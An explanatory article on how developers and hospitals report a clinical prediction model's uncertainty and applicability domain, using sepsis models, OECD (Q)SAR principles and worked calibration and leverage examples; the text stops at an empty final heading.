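# Reporting a Medical Model's Uncertainty and Limits of Use to the People Who Act on It

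## What has to be reported, and to whom

A clinical prediction model is a formula or program that uses facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure or a scan, to estimate the risk that the patient has a disease or will develop one. Doctors have used simple versions for decades. Newer ones are built by machine learning from the records of thousands of patients, and many run inside a hospital's electronic record and recalculate each patient's risk through the day. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* that most models give a single estimate of the risk, with no indication of how uncertain it is.

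A model that is accurate on average can still be wrong about a particular patient. Clinicians who act on its output need to know when that is likely, and so do the people who buy the model, license it or are affected by the result. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, illustrates the difficulty. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs look like those of many milder illnesses.

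### One patient and a risk of 12%

In an invented example, three hospitals pool the records of 60,000 emergency visits by adults, of which 3,000 (5%) led to sepsis within 24 hours. A model built from these records uses six inputs (age, temperature, pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and white cell count) to compute the probability of sepsis in the next 24 hours, and it raises an alert at 15% or more. The developers test it on visits they had held back and find an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.86. AUROC is the usual summary of how well a model ranks patients. A value of 0.86 means that, given one randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model scores the septic patient higher 86% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

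A 67-year-old woman arrives at a fourth hospital, which has bought the model. She has a fever, a fast pulse and a normal white cell count. The model estimates her risk of sepsis at 12%, no alert appears, and by evening she has sepsis.

The case may have been ambiguous. Perhaps, of every 100 patients with readings like hers, 12 develop sepsis and 88 have influenza or another illness that passes. Then the model's estimate of 12% was correct but still did not help her, because the six inputs cannot show which group she belongs to.

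The predicted probabilities may also be wrong. A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. Suppose that 1,000 patients at the fourth hospital scored about 12% last year, and 240 of them developed sepsis. Her risk would then have been nearer 24%, and the alert should have appeared. The AUROC can't reveal this error because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Halving every probability would leave the ranking unchanged, so the AUROC would still be 0.86.

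Or she may be unlike anyone in the development data, for example because she had chemotherapy ten days ago. The three original hospitals send such patients straight to a cancer ward, so the 60,000 visits include almost none of them. Chemotherapy suppresses white blood cells, so a count that would be reassuring in another patient may be uninformative in her. Her true risk might be 5% or 50%. Her record is out-of-distribution, meaning it differs markedly from the data the developers used to build the model. She is also outside the model's applicability domain, the range of patients, inputs and settings for which someone has shown its predictions to be reliable.

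Real sepsis models have the same problem. Epic Systems, which makes medical record software, sells one that 731 US hospitals were using in August 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports good AUROCs for it, from 0.82 to 0.92, across 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would have to set its alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37, on a scale from 0 to 100, even though each site had already tuned the model on its own past patients. A score of 30 therefore means different things at the two sites. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases also met the criteria within the first hour, before a blood count was available, and Epic itself considers scores from that period unreliable.

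A good average can also hide poor performance in a subgroup. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of running the untuned version of the same model silently at three hospitals in the Boston area. The AUROC was 0.86 over 31,951 hospitalisations, but 0.75 among patients over 69. Some drop is expected because age no longer helps to separate patients within a single age band, yet the AUROC was 0.86 or higher in both younger bands. The model therefore ranked patients least accurately in the age group with the most sepsis cases, 550 of the 1,049.

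### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty arises because the available inputs do not settle the outcome. For the woman whose readings fit both sepsis and influenza, data from a million more patients with the same six readings would only confirm the 12%. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's limited data or knowledge, and more relevant data could reduce it. For the woman on chemotherapy, records from 2,000 such patients would replace a guess with an estimate.

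A small sample alone can produce a great deal of epistemic uncertainty. Riley and colleagues built a model to predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, first on 40,830 patients and then on a random 500 of them. For one patient, the model built on 500 patients gave a risk of 24%, with a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%. A doctor could hardly act on an interval that wide, and would not know about it if the model reported only the 24%.

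Whether uncertainty counts as reducible (epistemic) or irreducible depends on the model's inputs. A lactate test, which measures a waste product that builds up when tissues lack oxygen, might settle the case that the first six inputs left open. The uncertainty would then have been irreducible only for a model without lactate. *Position Paper* (Fan, 2025) lists out-of-distribution uncertainty as a separate category, though in practice it overlaps heavily with epistemic uncertainty. Miscalibration is a measurable, correctable error that fits neither label well.

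The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. In *CURE-AI* (2026), a conceptual framework not yet tried on patients, Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha propose that software should request a missing test when the uncertainty is epistemic, and discourage further testing when the inputs are complete and the remaining uncertainty is biological. However, according to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* (2026), most clinical systems merge both kinds into one confidence score, and clinicians may then mistake a gap in the model's data for a medically difficult case.

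### Where the demand came from

Statisticians had long studied calibration when machine-learning researchers began asking how uncertain a prediction is for a single patient. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, argued that a medical model should be able to answer "I don't know". None of the four models they examined, which were among the most widely cited medical models published since 2016, had a way to withhold an answer. To show what was missing, they refitted a heart-disease model on 1,000 resampled versions of one dataset. Two patients had similar average risks, 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation of the predicted risk across the refitted models was 15.3 percentage points for one patient and 7.6 for the other.

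Two years later, Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues argued in *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient* that developers tune models for accuracy across a population, which leaves a clinician with no good answer when a patient asks "Are you sure?" They cited the sepsis alert systems that misfired during the COVID-19 pandemic, when a new disease changed how clinical measurements were related. False alarms became so common that some hospitals switched the systems off. They favoured conformal prediction, a method that turns model scores into sets or intervals that contain the true answer at a chosen average rate. Both papers are arguments, and neither tested whether clinicians who see the uncertainty make better decisions.

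Clinicians have since made this complaint themselves. For *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues interviewed 11 physicians in Belgium, five of them radiologists, and 16 patients of the University Hospital of Liège. One radiologist said, "The software will never say that it doesn't know", and other physicians also said that it gives an answer even where a doctor would stay undecided. The physicians thought AI would be most useful in the "gray zones" of diagnosis, where they also trusted it least. The sample of 11 volunteers is too small to show how common these views are, and four of the physicians had never used AI in practice. But in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), general practice trainees in Germany similarly said that language models' answers sound certain and that the limits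 come out only when the doctor pushes back.

### The domain statement and the case-level warning

Developers can meet this demand with two kinds of report. A domain statement describes a model's applicability domain in writing, and users receive it before they use the model. For the invented model, it would list the three hospitals, the patient group (adult emergency patients) and the six inputs, and state that the data include almost no one who had recently had chemotherapy. A case-level warning is a message shown with a single prediction when that prediction is uncertain or the patient lies outside the applicability domain. For the woman in the example, it might read: "Chemotherapy in the past 30 days. This model has not been tested in such patients."

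The US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts jointly issued *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* in 2024. It calls for detailed information when a hospital is deciding whether to acquire a device, and suggests on-screen warnings when particular inputs or outputs occur.

Neither report can do the other's work, as the three versions of the woman's case make clear.

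| Why the 12% misled | Her actual risk | What would have revealed it | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous case | 12% | The probability itself, close to the alert threshold | Case-level warning |
| Miscalibration at the fourth hospital | About 24% | A comparison of last year's predictions with outcomes | Domain statement, then correction of the model |
| Recent chemotherapy | Unknown | A comparison of her record with the development data | Both |

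Miscalibration is a property of a group of predictions, so nobody can detect it by looking at one patient. A hospital that relies only on case-level warnings will miss it.

A domain statement should also be kept separate from the intended use, which is the medical purpose, patients, users and setting for which a manufacturer markets a device. The invented model's maker might market it for all adults in emergency departments, which would include the woman on chemotherapy even though the evidence does not cover her. Manufacturers put such information in the labelling (the legally regulated information supplied with a device, including its instructions for use), and some also publish a model card, a short structured summary of a model's purpose, data, performance and limits.

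### Who needs which

A hospital buyer needs the domain statement before signing, to help judge whether the model will work on the hospital's patients. Wong and colleagues say a hospital has to check this on its own data. A useful statement therefore describes the development patients in enough detail for the buyer to compare them with local patients.

Regulators also read the domain statement, to compare what the manufacturer claims with what the evidence covers. They never see a warning about a particular patient, but they have reason to ask whether the warnings appear when they should. Riley and colleagues also mention the bodies that write clinical guidelines, which could rate a model lower if its individual estimates are very uncertain, and note that estimates will be least certain for patients with rare combinations of characteristics. An average also hides this greater uncertainty for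 rare patients.

The clinician at the bedside needs to know both the model's uncertainty and its limits of use. Clinicians are unlikely to reread a manual while a patient waits, so the warning shown with each case has to include whatever is relevant to that patient. The warning also has to lead to a next step. A developer may program the model to withhold its answer when a case meets a set rule (abstention), and a hospital may arrange for such cases to go to a named person or process (deferral).

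There is less agreement about what patients need. Riley and colleagues consulted patient groups, whose members generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predictions were. One member of a group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, recalled a consultant giving a 70% chance of survival and now wondered how reliable that figure was. The patients in Liège disagreed with one another. One compared the software to a plumber's tools, which a customer does not ask about, while another wanted to know whether AI had influenced the physician's opinion. Some of their physicians feared that mentioning AI would only confuse people. Riley and colleagues advise against presenting the uncertainty to every patient by default, which seems right as long as the clinician has the information when a patient asks.

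### Overreliance and underreliance

Reporting uncertainty is worthwhile only if it changes what people do, and they can misuse a model's output in two ways. Overreliance, also called automation bias, is following an output when it is wrong, as when a nurse sends the woman back to the waiting room because no alert appeared. Underreliance is rejecting an output when it is right. At the Boston hospitals there would have been about six false alerts for every true one, and a doctor who has just dismissed six false alerts may well dismiss the next one even if it is true.

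Both errors can occur in the same study. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which doctors judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. They disregarded correct AI advice in 16% of cases, and after seeing the AI's output they changed 9% of their initially correct assessments to incorrect ones.

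It is easy to reduce overreliance by increasing underreliance, and vice versa. Suppose the invented model produces 100 outputs, alert or no alert, of which 85 are right and 15 wrong. A clinician who follows them all makes 15 errors of overreliance. Now suppose the hospital puts a general caution on every screen, and the clinician responds by rejecting 20 outputs more or less at random. About 3 of those were wrong and 17 were right, so errors of overreliance fall to 12, but there are 17 new errors of underreliance and the total rises to 29. If warnings instead appear on only 20 outputs, 12 of them wrong, and the clinician rejects exactly those, the number of rejections is the same, but there are only 11 errors, 3 of overreliance and 8 of underreliance.

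The count gives every error equal weight, but some errors do more harm than others. Sending a septic patient home can be fatal, while an unnecessary blood test rarely is, so a hospital may reasonably accept several unnecessary tests to avoid sending one septic patient home. It needs a count of each kind of error to make that choice.

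## Stating where a model may be used

The idea of an applicability domain comes from toxicology. Testing every chemical in the lab for every kind of harm would take too long and cost too much, so chemists build models that predict toxicity from chemical structure. They call these (Q)SAR models, short for (quantitative) structure-activity relationship. The models work because similar molecules tend to behave alike, so a prediction has little evidence behind it when the molecule resembles nothing in the development data.

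In November 2004 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of industrialised countries, agreed on five principles for judging whether regulators can rely on such a model. The model should have a defined endpoint (the exact effect it predicts), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, appropriate measures of its performance and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism. The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2007) defines the domain as the range of structures and predicted values within which the model is reliable to a given degree, so the boundary depends on how much error the user can accept. A narrower domain usually means better predictions, but for fewer substances.

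Suppose chemists know how strongly ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol sedate an animal, and fit a line relating the effect to molecular weight. Pentanol is inside the domain because it belongs to the same family and its weight is between butanol's and hexanol's. Methanol is lighter than anything in the data and octanol is heavier, so both are outside the domain.

A model can predict badly even inside its domain. Many esters, a common class of organic compound, have a mild narcotic effect on aquatic life, and adding a halogen such as chlorine to a plain hydrocarbon chain does not change how the chain acts. But an ester with a halogen at one particular position is far more toxic, because it reacts with the organism's large molecules. A model trained on compounds that had each feature separately could miss this higher toxicity.

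### The reporting forms

Regulators found that even a valid model sometimes produced predictions they could not accept. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) therefore adds a check on each prediction. The input must be correct, the substance must lie within the model's domain, the prediction must be reliable, and the result must suit the regulatory purpose.

The developer fills in a form about the model, the person who applies it to a substance fills in another about the prediction, and an assessor checks both. The two forms resemble a domain statement and a case-level warning. In the model form, the Joint Research Centre's *QSAR Model Reporting Format* (2008), developers describe the domain, the method and software they used to define it, and its limits. In a separate field, they state whether the external test data were numerous enough and represented that domain. The second edition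 of the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2024) adds a form for results that combine several predictions.

If a substance is clearly outside the domain, the assessor should normally disregard the prediction. Near the edge, the assessor looks at how well the model predicted similar substances. New data can make a prediction from outside the domain usable if they show that the model performs well on closely related substances.

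### What happened to drug impurities outside the domain

Drug companies face this problem routinely. Medicines contain trace impurities, some of which may be mutagenic (damaging to DNA). Under the M7 guideline of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for medicines, a company without laboratory data on an impurity may screen it with two models, one based on expert-written rules and one statistical. If neither raises a concern, the company can treat the impurity as non-mutagenic. If either model flags the impurity as outside its domain, an expert generally has to review the case.

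*Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results* (Amberg, Andaya and colleagues, 2018) reports that 18% of impurities in drugs approved in 2016 and 2017 had an out-of-domain result. Companies dealt with 70% of difficult results by using expert knowledge, 21% by testing the impurity or controlling its level, and 6% by running another model. They did nothing further about the remaining 3%.

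The expert often looks for similar compounds that have already been tested. In one case, a statistical model did not recognise the phosphine group in two impurities, but two similar compounds containing that group had tested negative, so reviewers classed the impurities as non-mutagenic. In another case, the most similar tested compounds were mutagens, so the company had to treat the impurity as a mutagen too. Without such evidence, the company can run a laboratory test, or assume the impurity is mutagenic and keep it below a set limit.

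Amberg and colleagues pooled company data on 15,886 chemicals to find out how risky out-of-domain results are. All the chemicals had already undergone the Ames test, a standard test for mutations in bacteria, and 17% of them were mutagenic.

| Statistical model | Rule-based model | Chemicals | Proved mutagenic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | 7,978 | 8.1% |
| Out of domain | Negative | 2,027 | 11.8% |
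| Out of domain | Out of domain | 1,558 | 11.8% |
| Indeterminate | Negative | 668 | 23.2% |
| Out of domain | Positive | 296 | 36.2% |
| Positive | Positive | 1,253 | 59.7% |

A company that accepted the rule-based model's negative result for all 2,027 chemicals in the second row would have missed about 239 mutagens. At the rate in the first row, it would have missed about 164. So being outside the statistical model's domain raised the risk, but not by much. Chemicals inside the domain with conflicting evidence ("indeterminate") were mutagenic twice as often as those outside it. Some statistical models calculated a probability for out-of-domain chemicals. When that probability was below 0.2 and the rule-based model was negative, 8.8% of 1,415 chemicals were mutagenic, close to the rate for two clear negatives.

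These percentages apply to drug companies' chemicals, not to patients, and may be biased because companies have generally tested only the impurities they already suspected. But a hospital could use the same method by running a model on patients outside the model's domain, without showing clinicians the predictions, and counting how often it is wrong.

### Drawing the boundary

The simplest way to define a domain is to record the lowest and highest value of each input in the data. If the patients in the invented sepsis model's data were 18 to 97 years old, a 16-year-old is outside the domain. However, ranges miss unusual combinations. A temperature of 34.5°C and a pulse of 180 may each be within range even if no patient in the data had both.

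Distance methods use all the inputs together to measure how far a patient lies from the centre of the development data. One version, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for inputs that tend to rise and fall together. Temperature and pulse do, so the cold patient with the racing pulse would lie far from the centre.

Leverage is a related measure from linear regression. For a model with one input, a patient's leverage is

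h = 1/n + (x − mean)² / ((n − 1) × SD²)

where n is the number of development patients, x is the new patient's value and SD is the standard deviation. The usual cut-off is 3p/n, where p is the number of inputs plus one.

For a linear model that uses only age, built on 50 patients with a mean age of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, the cut-off is 3 × 2/50 = 0.12.

- For a 70-year-old, h = 1/50 + 10²/(49 × 100) = 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04, which is inside.
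- For a 20-year-old, h = 1/50 + 40²/(49 × 100) = 0.02 + 0.33 = 0.35, which is outside.

The boundaries fall at about 38 and 82 years. Leverage also determines how precise the fitted line is at a given age. The standard error at age 20 is about three times that at age 70, and even this assumes that the line stays straight down to age 20, where the data from these patients provide little or no evidence.

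A larger sample would barely move the boundary. With 50,000 patients of the same mean age and spread, the boundary would still lie about 22 years either side of the mean, because the cut-off shrinks as the sample grows. Leverage measures how unusual a patient is compared with the sample, so the developer still has to count how many patients in the sample were near the boundary.

Leverage can also miss a gap in the middle of the data. If 25 of the 50 patients were aged 50 and the other 25 were 70, the mean would still be 60 and the standard deviation about 10. A 60-year-old would have the lowest possible leverage, 0.02, although the data included nobody of that age. Density methods estimate how many development patients lie around each point, so they can find the gap. The OECD describes them as the most advanced of these methods, but they leave fewer cases inside the domain.

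None of these calculations would flag the woman on chemotherapy, because her age, temperature, pulse and white cell count are all ordinary and chemotherapy is not one of the six inputs. The OECD similarly warns that a chemical with low leverage may contain a toxic group that no chemical in the development data had. Software can compare each new patient with the development data, but only on the inputs it receives. The developers would learn about chemotherapy patients by asking the three hospitals which patients never reach their emergency departments.

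### A sepsis model that did not carry over

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, according to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Its probabilities were also poorly calibrated.

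Epic disputed the study, partly over what counts as sepsis, which Epic had defined using billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that a definition based on billing codes alone was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A hospital that saw Epic's accuracy figures without this definition could easily have expected the same accuracy at the bedside. The OECD's demand for a defined endpoint addresses this problem.

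The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, though a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. It performed worse at centres with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients, according to a later comparison described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Epic replaced the model in 2022 with version 2, which uses a different algorithm and which hospitals can tune on their own records. Its developers trained it on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and failing organs. In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues also ran the old version on the same patients. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2. When both were set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 7% to 14% of the patients the old version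 flagged had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% of those version 2 flagged.

The 2021 results are therefore out of date for version 2, but they still matter to many hospitals. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations still used the original model in August 2025, and 95 used the new one. A domain statement that leaves out the version number could mislead users of either version.

### What a medical statement has to cover

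A medical domain statement has to describe the patients, including those the developers left out, and where and how hospitals collect the data. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) trained version 2 of the model on earlier records from the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, then tested it silently on 198,494 encounters at the same hospitals. They excluded patients admitted directly to psychiatric services and those who went straight from the emergency department to the labour ward, so their results don't show how well the model performs for either group.

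A model's performance can vary by setting even within one hospital system. One model's AUROC for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. An overall figure would mislead a hospital planning to use the model in intensive care.

Equipment and input quality are easy to overlook. If a hospital's thermometers read half a degree lower than those at the development hospitals, the model will receive a lower temperature for the same fever and treat it as milder. Dutta and colleagues had to match each input to a local equivalent, and they entered room air when the record did not show how a patient was receiving oxygen. That is a sensible guess for most patients, but someone whose nurse has not yet recorded an oxygen mask will appear healthier than they are.

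Prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition, changes how often an alert is right, even if the model ranks patients equally well everywhere. Suppose the invented model catches 60% of sepsis cases and falsely flags 10% of patients without sepsis. Among 1,000 visits with 5% sepsis, it produces 30 true alerts and 95 false ones, so 24% of alerts are right. With 1% sepsis, it produces 6 true alerts and 99 false ones, so 6% are right. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, sepsis rates ranged from 2.2% to 7.1% across the four systems.

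Timing can change the results just as much. Across the four systems, 10% to 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria in the first hour without a blood count, when version 2's scores are unreliable. Dutta and colleagues found that the AUROC stayed the same when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only those from before the first lactate order. Since a lactate order often means someone already suspects serious illness, the lower figure may be closer to the model's value as an early warning.

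A statement also needs to describe how the developers measured performance. Tuttle and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.86 when they took each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they judged every score separately. The AUROC also depends on the definition of sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, it was 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under a public health definition. The scores there were not probabilities, so a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk.

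### Marketed, sampled and tested

Two ranges describe the evidence behind an intended use. The development range covers the patients the developers sampled to build the model, and the tested range covers the patients on whom someone has measured its performance. A statement that confuses the intended use with either range, or the ranges with each other, usually makes the evidence look broader than it is.

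Suppose the developers of the invented model had data on 60,000 visits by patients aged 18 to 97. They built the model on 48,000 of those visits and tested it on the other 12,000, which included 600 cases of sepsis. Only 150 of the test visits were by people over 90, and 8 of those patients had sepsis. Describing the model as "validated in adults aged 18 to 97" would be misleading, because 8 cases are too few to show whether it works in people over 90. Calling it "suitable for all adult emergency patients" would be worse, because that presents the intended use as a finding.

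Dutta and colleagues report an example of a group that was sampled but not usefully tested. Among 1,397 obstetric admissions, there was one case of sepsis under Sepsis-3 and one under the public health definition. The AUROC was 0.80 under Sepsis-3 and 0.04 under the public health definition, but each figure depends on a single case, so neither supports any conclusion about the model's use in obstetrics.

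Local tuning also limits where test results apply. The AUROCs in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues come from tuned copies of version 2, so they do not apply to a hospital that installs version 2 untuned.

### A useless statement and a usable one

A useless statement for the invented model might read: "Our model, validated on a large and diverse population of adults, predicts sepsis with excellent accuracy (AUROC 0.86). Clinicians should always use their own judgement." A buyer at the fourth hospital could not use it to compare the hospital's patients with the validation population, and a clinician would learn nothing from it about chemotherapy.

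A usable statement needs more detail, though it can still fit on a page. The figures below are invented, like the model.

| Item | What the statement says |
|---|---|
| Version and data | Version 1.0, built on visits from 2022 to 2024 |
| Intended use | Estimating the probability of sepsis (Sepsis-3) within 24 hours in adults in emergency departments |
| Development range | 48,000 visits to three hospitals, ages 18 to 97 |
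| Tested range | 12,000 other visits to the same hospitals, 600 with sepsis; AUROC 0.86, using one score per visit |
| Not tested | Any other hospital; hospital wards; intensive care |
| Too few to judge | People over 90 (150 test visits, 8 with sepsis) |
| Almost absent from the data | Patients who had chemotherapy in the past 30 days |
| Inputs and timing | All six inputs, with temperature from an ear thermometer; no estimate before the white cell count arrives |
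| Prevalence | 5% of visits |
| Before use elsewhere | Compare at least a year of local predictions with outcomes |
| Pregnancy | No information available |

At the fourth hospital, the comparison with local outcomes would reveal the miscalibration, and staff would know from the entry on chemotherapy not to rely on the model for patients like the woman in the example.

The last row follows the Joint Research Centre, which instructs developers to write "no information available" on its form when they cannot answer a question. If the statement did not mention pregnancy, a reader could assume that "adults" included pregnant women and that someone had checked the model in them.

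## Measuring the uncertainty of one prediction

A clinician who sees a predicted risk of 12% needs some idea of how far to trust it. Developers can report several numbers to help, but each measures something different, so a model can look good on one and bad on another. Most developers report none of them. In *Show and tell*, Marconi and Cabitza (2025) searched nine leading medical informatics journals from 2010 to 2023. Only 0.3% of the papers on machine learning mentioned quantifying, managing or evaluating uncertainty in their titles, abstracts or keywords. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the search would have missed papers that used other words.

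### Calibration plots

To check calibration, an analyst runs the model on patients whose outcomes are known and sorts them by predicted risk into groups, often ten of equal size. A calibration plot has each group's average predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the share who had the outcome on the vertical axis. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie along the diagonal. Points below it mean the predictions are too high.

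Two numbers summarise the plot. The calibration intercept, ideally 0, measures whether predictions are too low or too high on average. A positive value means the model underestimates risk. The calibration slope, ideally 1, measures the spread of the predictions. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, so high predicted risks are too high and low ones are too low.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through an example with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUROC was a very good 0.91 among 894 women, but 434 of them had cancer, while the model's probabilities added up to only about 353. The calibration slope was 0.93 and the intercept 0.81, so the spread of the predicted risks was about right but almost all of them were too low. A woman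 given a risk of 20% had an actual risk of about 36%.

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) treats the calibration plot with its confidence intervals as the main tool, because a model can overestimate some risks and underestimate others. A significance test is a poor substitute because in a small study it may miss serious miscalibration, and in a very large one it will detect errors too small to matter.

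### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning papers often replace the plot with one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, the analyst finds the absolute difference between the average predicted risk and the observed rate in each group, then averages these differences, weighted by group size. Suppose 800 patients have an average predicted risk of 5% and an observed rate of 4%, and another 200 have an average predicted risk of 30% and an observed rate of 20%. The ECE is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 percentage points, much smaller than the model's 10-point error for the patients most likely to set off an alert.

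*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that errors can also cancel within a group. If half of a group has a predicted risk of 11% and an observed rate of 19%, and the other half has the reverse, the group's average predicted risk and observed rate are both 15%, so it adds nothing to the ECE.

ECE depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries between groups. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), which studied the confidence figures that language models give for their own answers, going from 10 groups to 20 changed one model's ECE by about 13% on the same data. The change can be far larger. Suppose it is certain that half the patients have a disease and half do not, and a model gives everyone 50%. Its ECE is zero. If the model instead gives the healthy half 49.9% and the sick half 50.1%, and a boundary lies at 50%, the ECE rises to about 50 percentage points,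 although the new predictions are slightly better. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) uses a similar example.

Small samples inflate the ECE. With ten groups of 20 patients whose true risks are all close to 20%, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 7 percentage points by chance. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) found that a perfectly calibrated model can score worse than a mediocre one when data are scarce. A good ECE also doesn't make a model useful. A model that gives every emergency patient the average sepsis risk of 5% has an ideal ECE but can't show which patients are at higher risk.

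In *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, Lane (2025) counts 82 major calibration metrics, but the plot is still the better choice for a hospital. An ECE is useful mainly for comparing two models on the same patients with the same groups.

### Correcting a model locally

A hospital can often repair miscalibration without rebuilding the model. Suppose a fifth hospital buys the invented sepsis model and finds that only 12% of the patients given a 20% risk have sepsis. The usual correction adjusts the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability.

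1. The log-odds of 20% are ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.386.
2. The log-odds of 12% are ln(0.12/0.88) = −1.992.
3. The correction is the difference, −0.606, or about −0.61.
4. A prediction of 40% has log-odds of −0.405. Adding the correction gives −1.011, which is a probability of about 27%.

The ranking of patients and the AUROC stay the same, but with the threshold still at 15%, only patients whose original score was above about 24% now trigger an alert.

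This calculation assumes a calibration slope of one, so the same shift is right at every level of risk. If the slope were 0.5, a correction that still turned 20% into 12% would turn 40% into 18%, instead of the 27% given by the simple shift. It would also raise a prediction of 5% to about 6%, while the simple shift lowers it to 3%. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a model of COVID-19 deaths with a slope this low (0.50 across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries). The hospital therefore has to check predictions across the whole range of risks before it applies a single shift.

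The correction also needs enough patients. If the 12% came from 24 cases of sepsis among 200 patients, the true rate could plausibly be from 8% to 17%, and a prediction of 40% could be corrected to anything from 19% to 36%. In practice, analysts estimate the shift from all the patients, not from one group. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 100 to 200 patients with the outcome and at least 100 to 200 without it.

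Corrections to a model's predictions don't last. The same 2023 paper describes how EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, performed in 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. In 2001, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, while 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. The AUROC showed no steady decline, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have missed the growing overestimate of risk.

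### An interval around the risk

A risk interval gives a range for one patient, such as "12%, with a 95% interval from 8% to 17%", whereas calibration describes groups. Riley and colleagues recommend bootstrapping to obtain the interval, partly because it works with any kind of model. The developer draws a random sample from the development data, of the same size and with replacement, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all, then rebuilds the model from scratch, including any selection of inputs, and computes the patient's risk. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. For ordinary regression models, a formula based on the uncertainty of the model's coefficients is quicker. Bayesian models automatically produce a distribution of possible risks.

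The interval reflects how much the estimated risk would vary if the developers had sampled other patients from the same population. It does not measure how uncertain the patient's outcome is. If the estimated risk is 50% with an interval from 49% to 51%, the estimate is precise, but the patient is still about as likely to have the outcome as not. A narrow interval also does not mean that the estimate is right, because a large sample from hospitals unlike the one using the model can give precise but miscalibrated predictions.

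The interval also doesn't account for the developers' choices. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) estimated the risk of ovarian cancer for the same 100 women with 59,400 models. They varied the type of model, how they measured tumours and filled in missing values, and which hospital supplied the data (Leuven, Rome or Malmö).

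| What varied between models, each built on 10,000 patients | Average width of the 95% range for one woman | Models that disagreed with the majority decision |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random sample | 4 percentage points | 1% |
| Sample, modelling choices and hospital | 39 percentage points | 11% |

The average AUROC was 0.92 to 0.93 in both cases, so nobody could tell from it that the models disagreed about individual women. The larger samples were synthetic, generated from the records of about 1,000 real patients. The 39 points also depend on which variations the researchers tried. They think they understated the problem because they never changed the six inputs. Readers should treat a standard interval as showing the minimum uncertainty.

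A hospital that has bought a model usually can't run a bootstrap, because the vendor supplies only the final formula. It can instead use the confidence interval around its own calibration curve. In one test of a breast cancer model that Riley and colleagues describe, the interval for the actual risk of recurrence was 78% to 100% among women with a predicted risk of 80%. For a predicted risk of 20%, the interval was about 25% to 45%, which excludes the prediction and suggests miscalibration. The interval is the same for all patients with the same score, even those who are unusual in other ways.

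### Whether to show the interval

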